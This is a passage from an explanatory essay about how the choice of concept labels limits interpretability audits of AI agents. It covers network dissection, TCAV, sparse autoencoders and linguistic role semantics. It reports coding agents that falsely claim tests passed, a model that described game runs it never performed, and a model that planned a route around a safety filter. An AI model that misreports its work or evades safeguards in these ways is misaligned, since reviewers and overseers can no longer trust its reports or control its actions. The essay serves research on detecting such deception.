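# How the choice of concept labels limits what interpretability can find in AI agents

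## What it means to look for a concept inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers can study a network from outside, by giving it inputs and recording its outputs, or from inside, by examining what it computes in between. Much of the work from inside is a search for concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts, such as "a dog", "the colour red" or "words of praise". The survey adds that a concept need not have a natural description in any human language.

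A method that names the concepts it finds in a model chooses from a set of labels, called its concept vocabulary. Most vocabularies consist of labels for objects, textures and topics, which suited the image classifiers that early researchers studied. Many of the models that auditors now examine take actions, and labels made for things may describe these models poorly.

### From activations to labels

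When a language model processes "All tests passed", it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Each layer uses the list to compute an update and adds it, so the list at a late layer is the sum of the starting values and all the earlier updates. The numbers don't come with labels such as "test" or "success", and all the methods below are ways of assigning them.

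The simplest part of a model to label is a unit, meaning one neuron or, in an image network, one channel. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue". For this label to be accurate, the neuron should be strongly active when the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Raising or lowering its value by hand should also shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail this test because they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to humans.

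Researchers therefore also look for patterns spread over many units. They describe such a pattern as a direction, which assigns a fixed weight to each unit. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the strength of the pattern. Suppose a network has three units with activations 2, 0 and 1, and the direction for "blue" has weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The strength of "blue" is then 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. In real language models, adding one such direction to the activations can steer the model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not mean the direction is all there is to how the model represents refusal. They treat the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

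A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. To build one for tense, a researcher runs sentences marked "past" or "present" through the model, stores the activations from one layer and trains the classifier on them. The probe can only predict the labels the researcher supplied. If it sorts new sentences correctly, that layer carries information about tense, but the model may not use that information. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, note that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe may have picked up a mere correlation.

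A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a very large set of features without using labels. Each feature is a direction, and the SAE rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features. Usually, a language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they share, called an auto-label. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described an SAE feature that is active on phrases like "jackpot". The company's researchers call it a reward-discovery feature. An SAE can therefore learn features without a fixed list of concepts, but describing those features still requires a choice of vocabulary.

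### Why an agent's aims matter more than the objects it recognises

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. If it labels a husky a wolf, an auditor wants to know what in the picture misled it, and can largely explain the error using concepts such as fur, ears and snow. An agentic model, such as a network that plays a game or a language model that edits files and runs commands, chooses a sequence of actions in an environment. An auditor can't answer most questions about an agentic model from a list of what it recognises, because it could recognise the same things and act in many different ways. For example, a coding agent that has found a file of failing tests might repair the code or delete the tests.

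*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes the same point about dangerous outcomes. The concept of war could be active both in a system that believes a war has broken out and in one that has war as its goal, but only the second is trying to start a war. Barez and colleagues count intentions that don't show in the output, such as deception, among the cases where analysis of a model's mechanisms is most needed. Behavioural tests record what a model did under the conditions someone thought to test. An auditor also has to judge what the model will do under other conditions, and its plans and goals are a better guide to that than the objects it can identify.

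### The agent and the reviewer

Suppose a coding agent changes some code, then tells a reviewer that the tests passed so that the reviewer will merge it into the main version of the project.

Developers who delegate work to an agent rarely follow each step, and the agent's report is often the only account they read before accepting the result. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Overstatement was more common than outright invention. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing checks. One agent ran a code checker, filtered the output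 down to a line that read "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

Now suppose an auditor applies a vocabulary of topics to the agent's activations while it writes to the reviewer. The search returns code, tests and review. All three labels are correct, and they would be just as correct in each of these cases:

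| What happened | What the agent represents | What the message is for | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests and they passed | The tests passed | Informing the reviewer | Code, tests, review |
| The agent ran the tests and misread a failure as a pass | The tests passed | Informing the reviewer | Code, tests, review |
| The agent never ran the tests | It did not run them | Getting the code merged | Code, tests, review |

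The agent that misread the output made a mistake, but the one that skipped the tests and wrote the message to get its code merged was strategically deceptive, meaning it tried to make someone believe something false in order to bring about an outcome. The topic labels leave out everything that separates the two cases: who is telling whom, what the message asserts, whether the agent represents the assertion as true, and which later event the message is meant to produce.

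An auditor can recover part of this without looking inside the model. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test that compares an agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claims that tests passed but ran none. Such a log can reveal the false claim in the bottom row of the table, but not the purpose behind it. An agent might skip the tests and still write "tests pass" because reports in its training data usually end that way.

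*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to identifying purpose by controlling what the agent has been told. It defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation, and it gives the agent the relevant facts, which rules out much honest ignorance. Each task is run in a neutral version and in a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict of aims. On coding tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol's deception rate rose from 1.6% in the neutral version to 31.7% in the other, and the rates of the other eight models also rose. Across many runs, an increase in false claims when they are advantageous is good evidence of a purpose. For any single message, a judging model still has to infer the purpose from the transcript.

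Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case much like the reviewer example, with evidence from the model's activations. In a chat session without any tools for running code, an early version of the model wrote two strategies for a computer game opponent and then reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had run neither. Anthropic's researchers used a network that turns activations into English text, and its output at those words included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The researchers picked the case from transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged, so it can't show how often this happens. Anthropic had also warned that an earlier tool of this type can make up details. Still, the readout is useful because it expressed a whole statement, including the negation, which a list of topics can't do. It did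 not show what purpose the false report served.

### Three reasons for an empty result

Suppose the auditor searches the agent's activations for an intention to mislead the reviewer and finds nothing. The result has three possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

The model may have no such representation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) makes the general point that a model probably cannot represent a concept that its training data lacks. This explanation is unlikely for a large language model and a concept as common as lying, since the training text contains many examples of it. More likely, the model has the concept but is not using it on this occasion, as with the agent that misread its test output. In either case, the negative result is correct.

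The vocabulary may also lack a label for a concept in the model. Network dissection gives each unit the label whose marked image regions best overlap the regions where the unit is active. This requires a comprehensive set of concepts with labelled images for each, which Lee and colleagues observe is hard to obtain. Hand-labelled collections of text have the same weakness, and they exclude any concept that was not obvious to the labellers. In chess, researchers extracted concepts for which players had no name from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and then taught them to four top grandmasters. A search limited to existing chess terms would have missed these concepts.

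Finally, the method may be unable to express that kind of content, however long its list of labels. A later variant of dissection replaces the hand-made labels with the 20,000 most common English words and picks the best match for each unit. That list could plausibly include "agent", "reviewer", "tests" and "merge". But the method cannot return "The agent tells the reviewer that the tests passed so that the reviewer will merge the code", because it gives each unit one word and the content depends on how the words combine. Other methods have different limits. A method that looks for single directions will do badly on a concept that the network encodes in some other shape. Most techniques for tracing a model's computation explain the choice of one token, while a plan may take hundreds of tokens to carry out.

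In all of these cases, the search returns nothing. An auditor can test for a missing label by adding it, with labelled examples, and searching again. If the new search finds something, the vocabulary was the problem. If it doesn't, the auditor still cannot tell whether the intention is absent or the method cannot detect intentions. The main danger is that an auditor will take an empty result as proof that the model is harmless, when the cause was a short list of labels or a method that cannot detect intentions.

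### When the nearest label is the wrong one

A match can also mislead. A method that picks the closest label from a list will nearly always return one, even if no label fits. For example, the coding agent might have a feature that tracks whether the reviewer is likely to accept a claim without checking it. If the labels are all topics, the closest would be "review". The auditor would expect a coding agent to represent code review and so would move on, whereas an empty result might have prompted another look.

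*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures how far off such matches can be. For each pair of SAE neurons, the study describes in words the tokens they share, then looks up the neuron that corresponds to that description. For 24 of 37 pairs, the search led to a third, much larger neuron. A language model judged 23 of these third neurons and rated 12 as unrelated in meaning. For example, the description "farming terms" led to a neuron for everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns.

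Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from a feature even when its label fits. Anthropic monitored one of its models during training with SAE features that its researchers had matched to a list of prespecified concepts, including deception. They had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a risky permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active while it did this, but text decoded from its activations described the workaround as legitimate. The researchers concluded that the features tracked the evasion of a check and did not show that the model regarded the evasion as wrong.

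Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the problem goes deeper than any particular list of labels. They start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so even a neuron that tracks "sentiment" fairly well probably differs systematically from the human concept. They conclude that understanding AI will require new words. They concede that a long enough description in existing words might capture any machine concept, but think it would be too cumbersome to use. Their argument is about missing words, but every part of the reviewer example has an ordinary English name, and a list of labels still cannot state that the agent is the one telling the reviewer, or for what purpose.

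## How a fixed list of labels decides what dissection reports

Network dissection makes the effect of a label list easy to see, because the researcher fixes the list before looking at the network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017) to find out what single units in image classifiers respond to. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses it to name directions that an algorithm learned without labels. In 2019 another group added the names of actions to the list and dissected a network that recognises actions in videos. This changed the main label of 953 of the network's 2,048 units, although the network stayed the same.

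### The pictures and their labels

The labels come with Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which merges five earlier collections of pictures. Annotators had labeled most of the pictures pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture.

| Category | Example | Number of labels | Average pictures per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | flower | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 |
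| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 |
| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts add up to 1,376, although Bau and colleagues describe testing a unit against 1,197 labels. None of the categories covers actions. The researchers reduced every label to an English word and dropped position words such as "left" and "top". A black pixel in a region marked "left front cat leg" therefore has three labels: "cat", "leg" and "black". This made the labels consistent across the five collections, but it removed the original annotation's information about how the parts fit together.

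### How a unit gets its label

To dissect a unit, the researcher runs every picture through the network and records the unit's activation at each position, which gives a coarse map for each picture. The researcher then chooses a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all pictures, enlarges each map to the size of its picture, and keeps the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask, M. The pixels that annotators marked with a given label form a second mask, L.

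The score for the pair is called intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over pictures:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums include only pictures that have some label from the same category, so a picture with no texture label does not affect the score for "swirly". A score of 1 means the masks coincide. Bau and colleagues accept a label if its score is above 0.04, and if several labels pass, they report only the one with the highest score. The cut-off is lenient, because two masks of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. Changing the cut-off changed how many units got a label but not how the networks ranked.

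This example uses an invented unit and a collection of 1,000 pictures with 10,000 pixels each. For simplicity, every picture has labels from every category. The threshold leaves 50,000 pixels in the unit's mask, or 0.5% of the 10 million total. Most of the pixels in the mask lie on the white water around surfers.

| Label | Pixels marked | Shared with the unit | In either mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
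| Person | 300,000 | 12,000 | 338,000 | 0.036 |
| Sea | 500,000 | 35,000 | 515,000 | 0.068 |
| Bubbly | 60,000 | 9,000 | 101,000 | 0.089 |
| Surfing (if on the list) | 80,000 | 28,000 | 102,000 | 0.275 |

If "surfing" were not on the list, dissection would label the unit a "bubbly" detector. "Sea" covers 70% of the unit's mask and "bubbly" only 18%, but "sea" has a lower IoU because most of the sea in the pictures lies outside the mask. IoU is meant to penalise labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes testing whether a score does this by adding the label to random inputs and checking that the score falls. IoU passes in the simplest case, where a label fits a unit perfectly, because doubling the label's marked area halves the score.

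The size of a label's marked area also limits the score it can get with any unit. In this collection, a label with fewer than 2,000 marked pixels can't pass the cut-off even if a unit is at its most active on every one of them, because the threshold is low enough that the unit's mask also includes more than 48,000 places where it responds less strongly to other things. Rare events are therefore hard to detect this way even when they are on the list.

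Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly. When they checked the method with human raters, the raters accepted 71% of its labels as good descriptions in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, and the researchers attribute the 37% to a shortage of suitable colour and texture labels. Some of the method's labels were near misses, such as "chequered" for a unit that people saw as a window detector and "crosswalk" for one where they saw horizontal lines.

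### When the user supplies the examples

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) lets the user define any concept by collecting pictures of it, so it seems to avoid a fixed list. The experiments in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, the user collects striped pictures and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the striped pictures.

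For each zebra picture x, the user then computes a sensitivity:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations at that layer and h for the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 out of 100 pictures, the score is 0.8.

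The result depends on the example pictures, much as dissection depends on its list of labels. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of pictures yields a vector. They therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures for comparison, and discard any concept whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. This removes vectors with no consistent effect, but one that passes can still have a misleading name, because it captures whatever the example pictures have in common. When they trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits and ties.

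The vector also depends on which pictures the user compares the concept pictures with. In one simple version of the method, the vector is the average activation for the concept pictures minus the average for the comparison pictures, so any change in the comparison average shifts the vector by the same amount. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the comparison set is rather arbitrary and that earlier work had largely overlooked its influence. Using more comparison pictures makes the vector more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that each doubling of the number of random examples roughly halves the variance of the vectors. But if the comparison pictures are the wrong kind, the vector will still represent the wrong contrast, however many are used.

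An auditor could use the same technique on the coding agent from the reviewer example, with messages in place of pictures. To test for "persuading the reviewer", the auditor would need persuasive messages and others to compare them with. If the persuasive ones happened to be longer, the vector would partly measure length. A failed search would be just as hard to interpret. *FastCAV* (2025) follows the usual convention that if the classifier separates the two sets poorly, the network has not sufficiently learned the concept, but badly chosen examples could also cause poor separation.

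### Adding 549 actions to the list

In *Multi-Moments in Time* (2019), Monfort, Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a missing category affects what dissection reports. They built a collection of about a million three-second videos with two million action labels, and trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition design, to recognise the actions. They wanted to dissect this network, but Broden had no action labels.

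They therefore took the middle frame from 500 random videos for each action in three video collections. Online workers confirmed that the action was visible in the frame and drew boxes around the regions that mattered most for recognising it. The researchers kept the regions on which several rounds of workers agreed, and a final round of workers checked that the action was recognisable from the cropped region alone. This left 67,468 frames covering 549 actions. They then dissected the network's last block, which has 2,048 units, with three different lists:

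| List | Units with a label | Share of all units | Different concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden only | 1,351 | 66% | 185 |
| Actions only | 1,995 | 97% | 140 |
| Both | 2,023 | 99% | 211 |

With Broden alone, an auditor would have concluded that a third of the block's units had no describable function. Many of the labels that Broden did provide were also replaced by better ones. Unit 2025, one of 953 units whose main label changed, went from "bubbly" to "surfing". The paper does not specify whether the 953 include the 672 units that had no label before. If they do, only 281 units switched from one label to another.

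Dissection with the combined list found 211 concepts, more than the 185 found with Broden alone, but it missed at least 94 of those 185. Of the 211, 120 were actions, which leaves only 91 objects, scenes, parts, textures and materials. The method gives each unit only its highest-scoring label and counts a concept as found only if it is the top label for at least one unit. The missing concepts were no longer counted because actions now scored higher on their units. The number of actions found also fell, from 140 to 120, because they had to compete with Broden's labels.

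About 1,323 units pass the cut-off with both a Broden label and an action label, which is nearly every unit that Broden could label. This figure is the sum of the results for the two separate lists minus the combined result (1,351 + 1,995 − 2,023). For these units, dissection reports whichever of the two acceptable labels scored slightly higher, which can be the less informative one. For example, Monfort and colleagues found one unit that responded to burning with smoke and another that responded to burning with a flame. Both got the label "burning", although "smoke" and "flame" would have distinguished them.

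The new frames may also have contributed to the loss. Each unit's threshold depends on the whole collection of pictures. If the researchers recalculated the thresholds after adding the action frames, as the method requires, the threshold rose for units that are strongly active on those frames. Those units' masks on the old Broden pictures would have shrunk, which would have lowered some of their old scores.

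### How much of the gain is real

A longer list gives each unit more chances to match a label. Of the 697 units without a Broden label, 672 gained one when the actions were available. That is 96%, the same share that would be expected if each of the 549 actions had an independent 0.6% chance of passing the cut-off for any given unit.

Chance is unlikely to produce a rate that high. Each action had about 123 frames. Suppose the boxes cover 40% of a frame on average and a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the action frames. To score above 0.04 for one action, the unit would need about 4.4% of its active pixels to lie inside that action's boxes. That is about 60 times what random scatter would give, because those boxes make up only 0.07% of the total area. A unit that passes must be responding to something much more common in frames of that action than elsewhere.

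A unit can match the boxes for an action while responding to something else in them. A box for surfing encloses a person, a board and a wave, so a unit that responds to surfboards would overlap these boxes well. Dissection would then label the unit "surfing" unless the list also included surfboards and they were well marked in the images. The boxes also don't record who does what, so a region labelled "chasing" in a frame of two dogs doesn't show which dog is chasing the other.

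Still frames also leave out the order of events. The middle frame of a door opening can look just like the middle frame of a door closing. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a video classifier whose motion concepts are short sequences of body poses. When they reversed a video of a person bowing, the classifier changed its answer from bowing to a burpee, even though the frames were the same. They also asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how well different kinds of concept matched the motion in the clips that activated them most. Pose sequences averaged 4.3, labels defined by experts 3.4 and labels written by a language model 2.3. Verbs attached to single frames probably miss much of what a video network represents.

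The network's training also favoured the new labels. Its last block feeds an output layer that sorts videos into 292 actions, so Monfort and colleagues expected action labels to fit there. In a related network, they found that objects and scenes appeared without any training to recognise them, while action labels appeared mainly in the last block. This supports the view that the action labels describe something real, since representing actions is most useful in the block closest to the output. However, networks trained on a different task may not show as large a gain. The frames also came partly from the collection that supplied the training videos, which could have raised the scores further.

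### The same network with different pictures

The Multi-Moments comparison changed the pictures as well as the labels, because the action labels came with their own pictures. Changing the pictures alone can have a large effect. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) dissected one scene-recognition network twice, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, two subsets of Broden that both have labels for objects and parts. Of the 123 units that got a label from both, 60 got very different ones (the paper's appendix counts 69). One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Another changed from "washer" to "bicycle".

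Many units respond to several unrelated things, so each collection might have picked up a different one. The researchers checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both labels. Part of the explanation is that the two collections contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

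TCAV had the same problem. For each of 32 concepts that were common enough in both collections, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each collection and measured the angle between the two. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Yet the vectors picked out their concepts reasonably well within their own collections. The two vectors for "rock" were almost exactly at right angles, so the direction an analyst found for "rock" would depend on the photographs used.

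La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, show that dissection can report irrelevant labels when the pictures have little to do with the network's task. They examined a classifier of bird species using ADE20K, which has no bird labels detailed enough for that task. The best-matching labels for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an overlap of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Both scores are far above the usual cut-off, so a high score doesn't guarantee a relevant label. People rated the relevance of these descriptions at 1.51 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for descriptions from a list made for birds.

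A control for the action experiment would keep the pictures fixed and change only the labels. Annotators would mark the objects, parts and scenes in the same 67,468 action frames, using the same kind of box. Researchers would dissect the network with those labels alone, then again with the action labels added, and the difference would be the gain from the action labels. A third run, with the action names shuffled at random among the boxes, would show how many units match only because the list is longer. The frames would also have to include people carrying boards up the beach, to separate units that detect surfing from units that detect surfboards. Monfort and colleagues did not report such a control.

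Bau and colleagues ran a related check on the original list. They mixed the units of one layer with a random rotation, which keeps all the information in the layer but spreads it differently over the units. The number of different concepts found fell by 80%. The original matches therefore depended on the units that training had produced, and would not appear in just any mixture of them. Repeating the rotation with the 549 actions on the list would be an easy first test, because it needs no new annotation.

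### Labels that are harder to learn than the answer

Even a label that is on the list and matches well may play no part in the network's computation. An explanation such as "the network recognised a bathroom because it saw a toilet and a shower" depends on the network being able to detect toilets and showers first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this ability by training simple classifiers to detect Broden's labels from the features of a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common labels comparable, where 100% is perfect. The median was 7.6% for Broden's labels and 37.5% for the scene classes that those labels are supposed to explain. For bird pictures the gap was wider, at 2.3% for the labels and 65.9% for the species.

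In one of their examples, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five labels that contributed most to its explanation were "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%). If the network finds bathrooms more easily than bathtubs, it probably uses other evidence, such as tiles or the overall layout. The bathtub would then appear in the explanation only because bathrooms contain bathtubs.

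The comparison is somewhat unfair because the scene classes were learned from a very large number of pictures, while some labels had little more than ten examples. A small object is also harder to detect than the scene that fills the picture. The result is still good reason to doubt explanations built from these labels, because the analyst has no evidence that the network detects them reliably.

A longer list can achieve only so much, because the extra labels tend to be rarer and more specific, which makes them harder to detect and harder for people to use. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to pick out the concepts present in a picture, participants found 72% of them when choosing from a list of 8 but only 57% from a list of 32.

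### Stable labels from an incomplete list

Adding labels costs surprisingly little in statistical terms. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a label's measured score can be from its true score, meaning the one that an unlimited supply of pictures would give. If the score is simply the share of pictures on which unit and label agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every label on the list is at most

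√( log(2C/δ) / 2n )

where C is the number of labels and n the number of pictures. Because C appears inside a logarithm, extending the list from Broden's 1,197 labels to 1,746 raises this limit by less than 2% at δ = 0.05. Doubling the number of pictures lowers it by 29%. The limits for IoU have a similar form, but only pictures in which the unit is active or the label is present count towards n, so rare labels need a much larger collection.

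Yan and colleagues also propose a way to test how stable the labels are. They draw 100 new samples from the probe pictures, dissect the network with each one, and count how often a unit gets the same label. On a standard image classifier, network dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, a variant that doesn't use marked regions. CLIP-Dissect also tended to return abstract words such as "fostering".

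Neither result can show that a label is missing from the list. The error limit guarantees that the chosen label is close to the best one on the list, and the guarantee for the stability test explicitly assumes that the list contains the right concept. La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that appeared to respond to shops and shop windows, but their list had neither label. The method returned "trade name" and "brand name", which appear on shop fronts. When they added the missing labels and had a segmentation model mark shops and shop windows in the pictures, the overlap rose. Before that, the method could have returned "trade name" every time the pictures were resampled.

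## How linguists describe events, roles and verbs

A dissection label such as "chasing" doesn't show who is chasing whom. Since the 1960s, linguists and philosophers have developed notations that record this, and others that record whether an event was finished or the purpose of an action. They designed these notations for sentences, so an auditor would apply them to a sentence about the model, such as "The agent told the reviewer that the tests had passed".

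### Events as things with properties

The philosopher Donald Davidson's essay *The Logical Form of Action Sentences* (1967) starts with a problem about adverbs. If Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom, with a knife, at midnight, it follows that Jones buttered the toast. Standard logic can represent the long sentence as a relation between five things (Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight) and the short one as a relation between two. But these are separate relations, and nothing in the notation makes the short sentence follow from the long one.

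Davidson solved this by treating the buttering as a thing in its own right, an event that has a date and happens only once. The adverbs then describe the event:

∃x (Buttering(Jones, the toast, x) & In(the bathroom, x) & With(a knife, x) & At(midnight, x))

In words, there is an event x in which Jones buttered the toast, and x was done in the bathroom, with a knife, at midnight. Deleting any of these descriptions from a true statement leaves a true statement, so the inference is valid.

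An MIT OpenCourseWare question sheet on the essay includes a version in which each part has its own "there is an event". That version would be true even if Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen at noon, as long as some other event took place in the bathroom, another involved a knife and another happened at midnight. A search that returns the labels "message", "reviewer" and "merge" likewise doesn't tie them to one event.

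Davidson wrote intention as a relation between a person and a statement of what the person did, "it was intentional of x that p", rather than as a property of the event. He did this because the same event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Suppose the coding agent misreads a failed test run and reports a pass. With one message, it intentionally tells the reviewer the result as it understands it and unintentionally tells the reviewer something false. Labeling the whole message "intentional" can't capture this difference.

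Other properties cause similar trouble. In *Framing Event Variables*, Pietroski imagines that Alvin chased Theodore gleefully but not skilfully, while Theodore chased Alvin skilfully but not gleefully. If both descriptions are of a single event, that event was both gleeful and not gleeful. One way to avoid this contradiction is to attach the property to a participant in the event, as several of the later schemes do.

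### Roles and frames

Davidson's notation shows that Jones did the buttering only by listing Jones first. Later work gave each participant a clause of its own. Rudinger, Teichert and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling*, write "The cat ate the rat" in this style as:

∃e [eat(e) ∧ Agent(e, cat) ∧ Patient(e, rat)]

Agent and Patient are thematic roles, the parts that participants play in an event. Many verbs share these roles, so in the notation the cat that eats and the program that sends a message are both Agents.

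The linguist Charles Fillmore proposed a list of such roles in *The Case for Case* (1968). In "John opened the door with the key", "The key opened the door" and "The door opened", the grammatical subject changes, but the door is always the thing that opens, and the key, when mentioned, is always the instrument. Fillmore listed six roles, and later lists were longer. Lecture notes from San Diego State University list nine and include an example that suggests the list may be incomplete. In "He gave him a sum of money besides the cattle", none of the nine roles fits "the cattle".

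Fillmore later made the situation the starting point. A frame is a type of situation together with its participants. "Buy", "sell", "pay" and "cost" belong to one frame, a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller, goods and money. Understanding any of these verbs requires knowing roughly how such a transaction works. FrameNet is a database based on this idea. *Border Conflicts* describes the project's work as identifying the frames that words evoke and defining the participants essential to each.

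Two other databases give verbs roles in different ways:

| Database | What has its own set of roles | Label for a killer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrameNet | Each type of situation | Killer or Cause | Verbs, nouns and longer expressions |
| VerbNet | Each class of verbs with similar grammar | Agent | More than 5,000 verbs |
| PropBank | Each sense of each verb | ARG0 | About 4,500 senses of 3,300 verbs |

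FrameNet's roles are the most specific. PropBank's labels are the least informative because their numbers change meaning from verb to verb, except for ARG0, which is usually the doer, and ARG1, which is usually the thing affected. In the University of Colorado's PropBank entry for *deceive*, ARG2 is the matter lied about, but in its entry for *hoax*, ARG2 is the ruse and ARG3 is the matter lied about. An auditor who searched a model for "ARG2" would therefore be looking for a mixture of different roles.

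VerbNet uses the same role labels across verbs, but these labels can imply too much. VerbNet defines an Agent as a participant that acts intentionally or consciously. *Semantic Proto-Roles* (Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues, 2015) cites a newspaper sentence about an antibody killing a cell, in which the antibody has this label. A coding agent would likewise get the label Agent for any message it sent, so the auditor would be assuming an intention without evidence for it.

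### The entries for deceiving, intending and purpose

Two online collections, PreMOn and Framester, reproduce FrameNet's definitions. The entries most relevant to the reviewer example are *Statement*, *Deception_scenario* and *Trap* in PreMOn, and *Purpose* in Framester.

| Frame | Participants | What the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Speaker, Addressee, Message, Topic, Medium | The Speaker uses language to address a Message to the Addressee |
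| Deception_scenario | Deceiver, Victim, Topic, Phenomenon | The Deceiver attempts to give the Victim an incorrect understanding of the Topic, perhaps by presenting a misleading Phenomenon |
| Trap | Deceiver, Victim, Trap | The Deceiver also expects the Victim to act on the misunderstanding and suffer harm |
| Purpose | Agent, Goal, Means, Restrictor, Domain | The Agent wants a Goal that does not yet hold and is planning or working towards it |

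Trap comes closest to strategic deception, because it includes both the false belief and the action the deceiver expects to result from it. Unlike strategic deception, it also requires harm to the victim. For example, a reviewer who is deceived into merging untested code is not harmed if the code happens to work.

The definition of Deception_scenario can be read in two ways. On the looser reading, the agent tries to give the reviewer an understanding that happens to be incorrect, so an agent that honestly misreads its test output fits the frame. The stricter reading excludes honest mistakes because it requires the agent to intend the understanding to be incorrect. FrameNet also has a frame for candour, which concerns the "truth or sincerity" of a message, according to PreMOn's *Speaker*. That wording groups truth with sincerity, the two things an auditor most needs to separate, since an honest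 mistake is sincere but false.

According to FrameNet's Purpose entry, it can be hard to tell whether a noun names the one who has the goal or the means of reaching it. In "The goal of this paper is to determine...", the paper could be either, and FrameNet's annotators label it as both. "The goal of the coding agent is to get the change merged" is ambiguous in the same way. The developer who set the task might have the goal, with the agent as the means, or the agent itself might have the goal.

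VerbNet puts "deceive" and "mislead" in a class of 20 verbs, *trick-59.2* (2018), with an Agent, a Patient and a short formula for the verbs' shared meaning. In the formula, the Agent causes the event, the Patient does something during it, and the Agent's manner is deceptive. The formula includes no belief or false statement, and the class also contains "blackmail" and "extort", which need not involve deceiving anyone. For "intend" and "plan", VerbNet's formula is that the Agent attempts the thing intended, but an agent can intend to delete failing tests tomorrow without having attempted anything yet.

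PropBank defines the ARG0 of "deceive" as the "liar", but its annotators apply the role more loosely. In one of the entry's examples, ARG0 is an argument that someone calls self-deceptive. Another refers to an editor's "deception" of colleagues in a sentence that explicitly makes no claim about the editor's intent. So a collection of examples with this label would mix lies with things that merely mislead.

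### From fixed roles to properties

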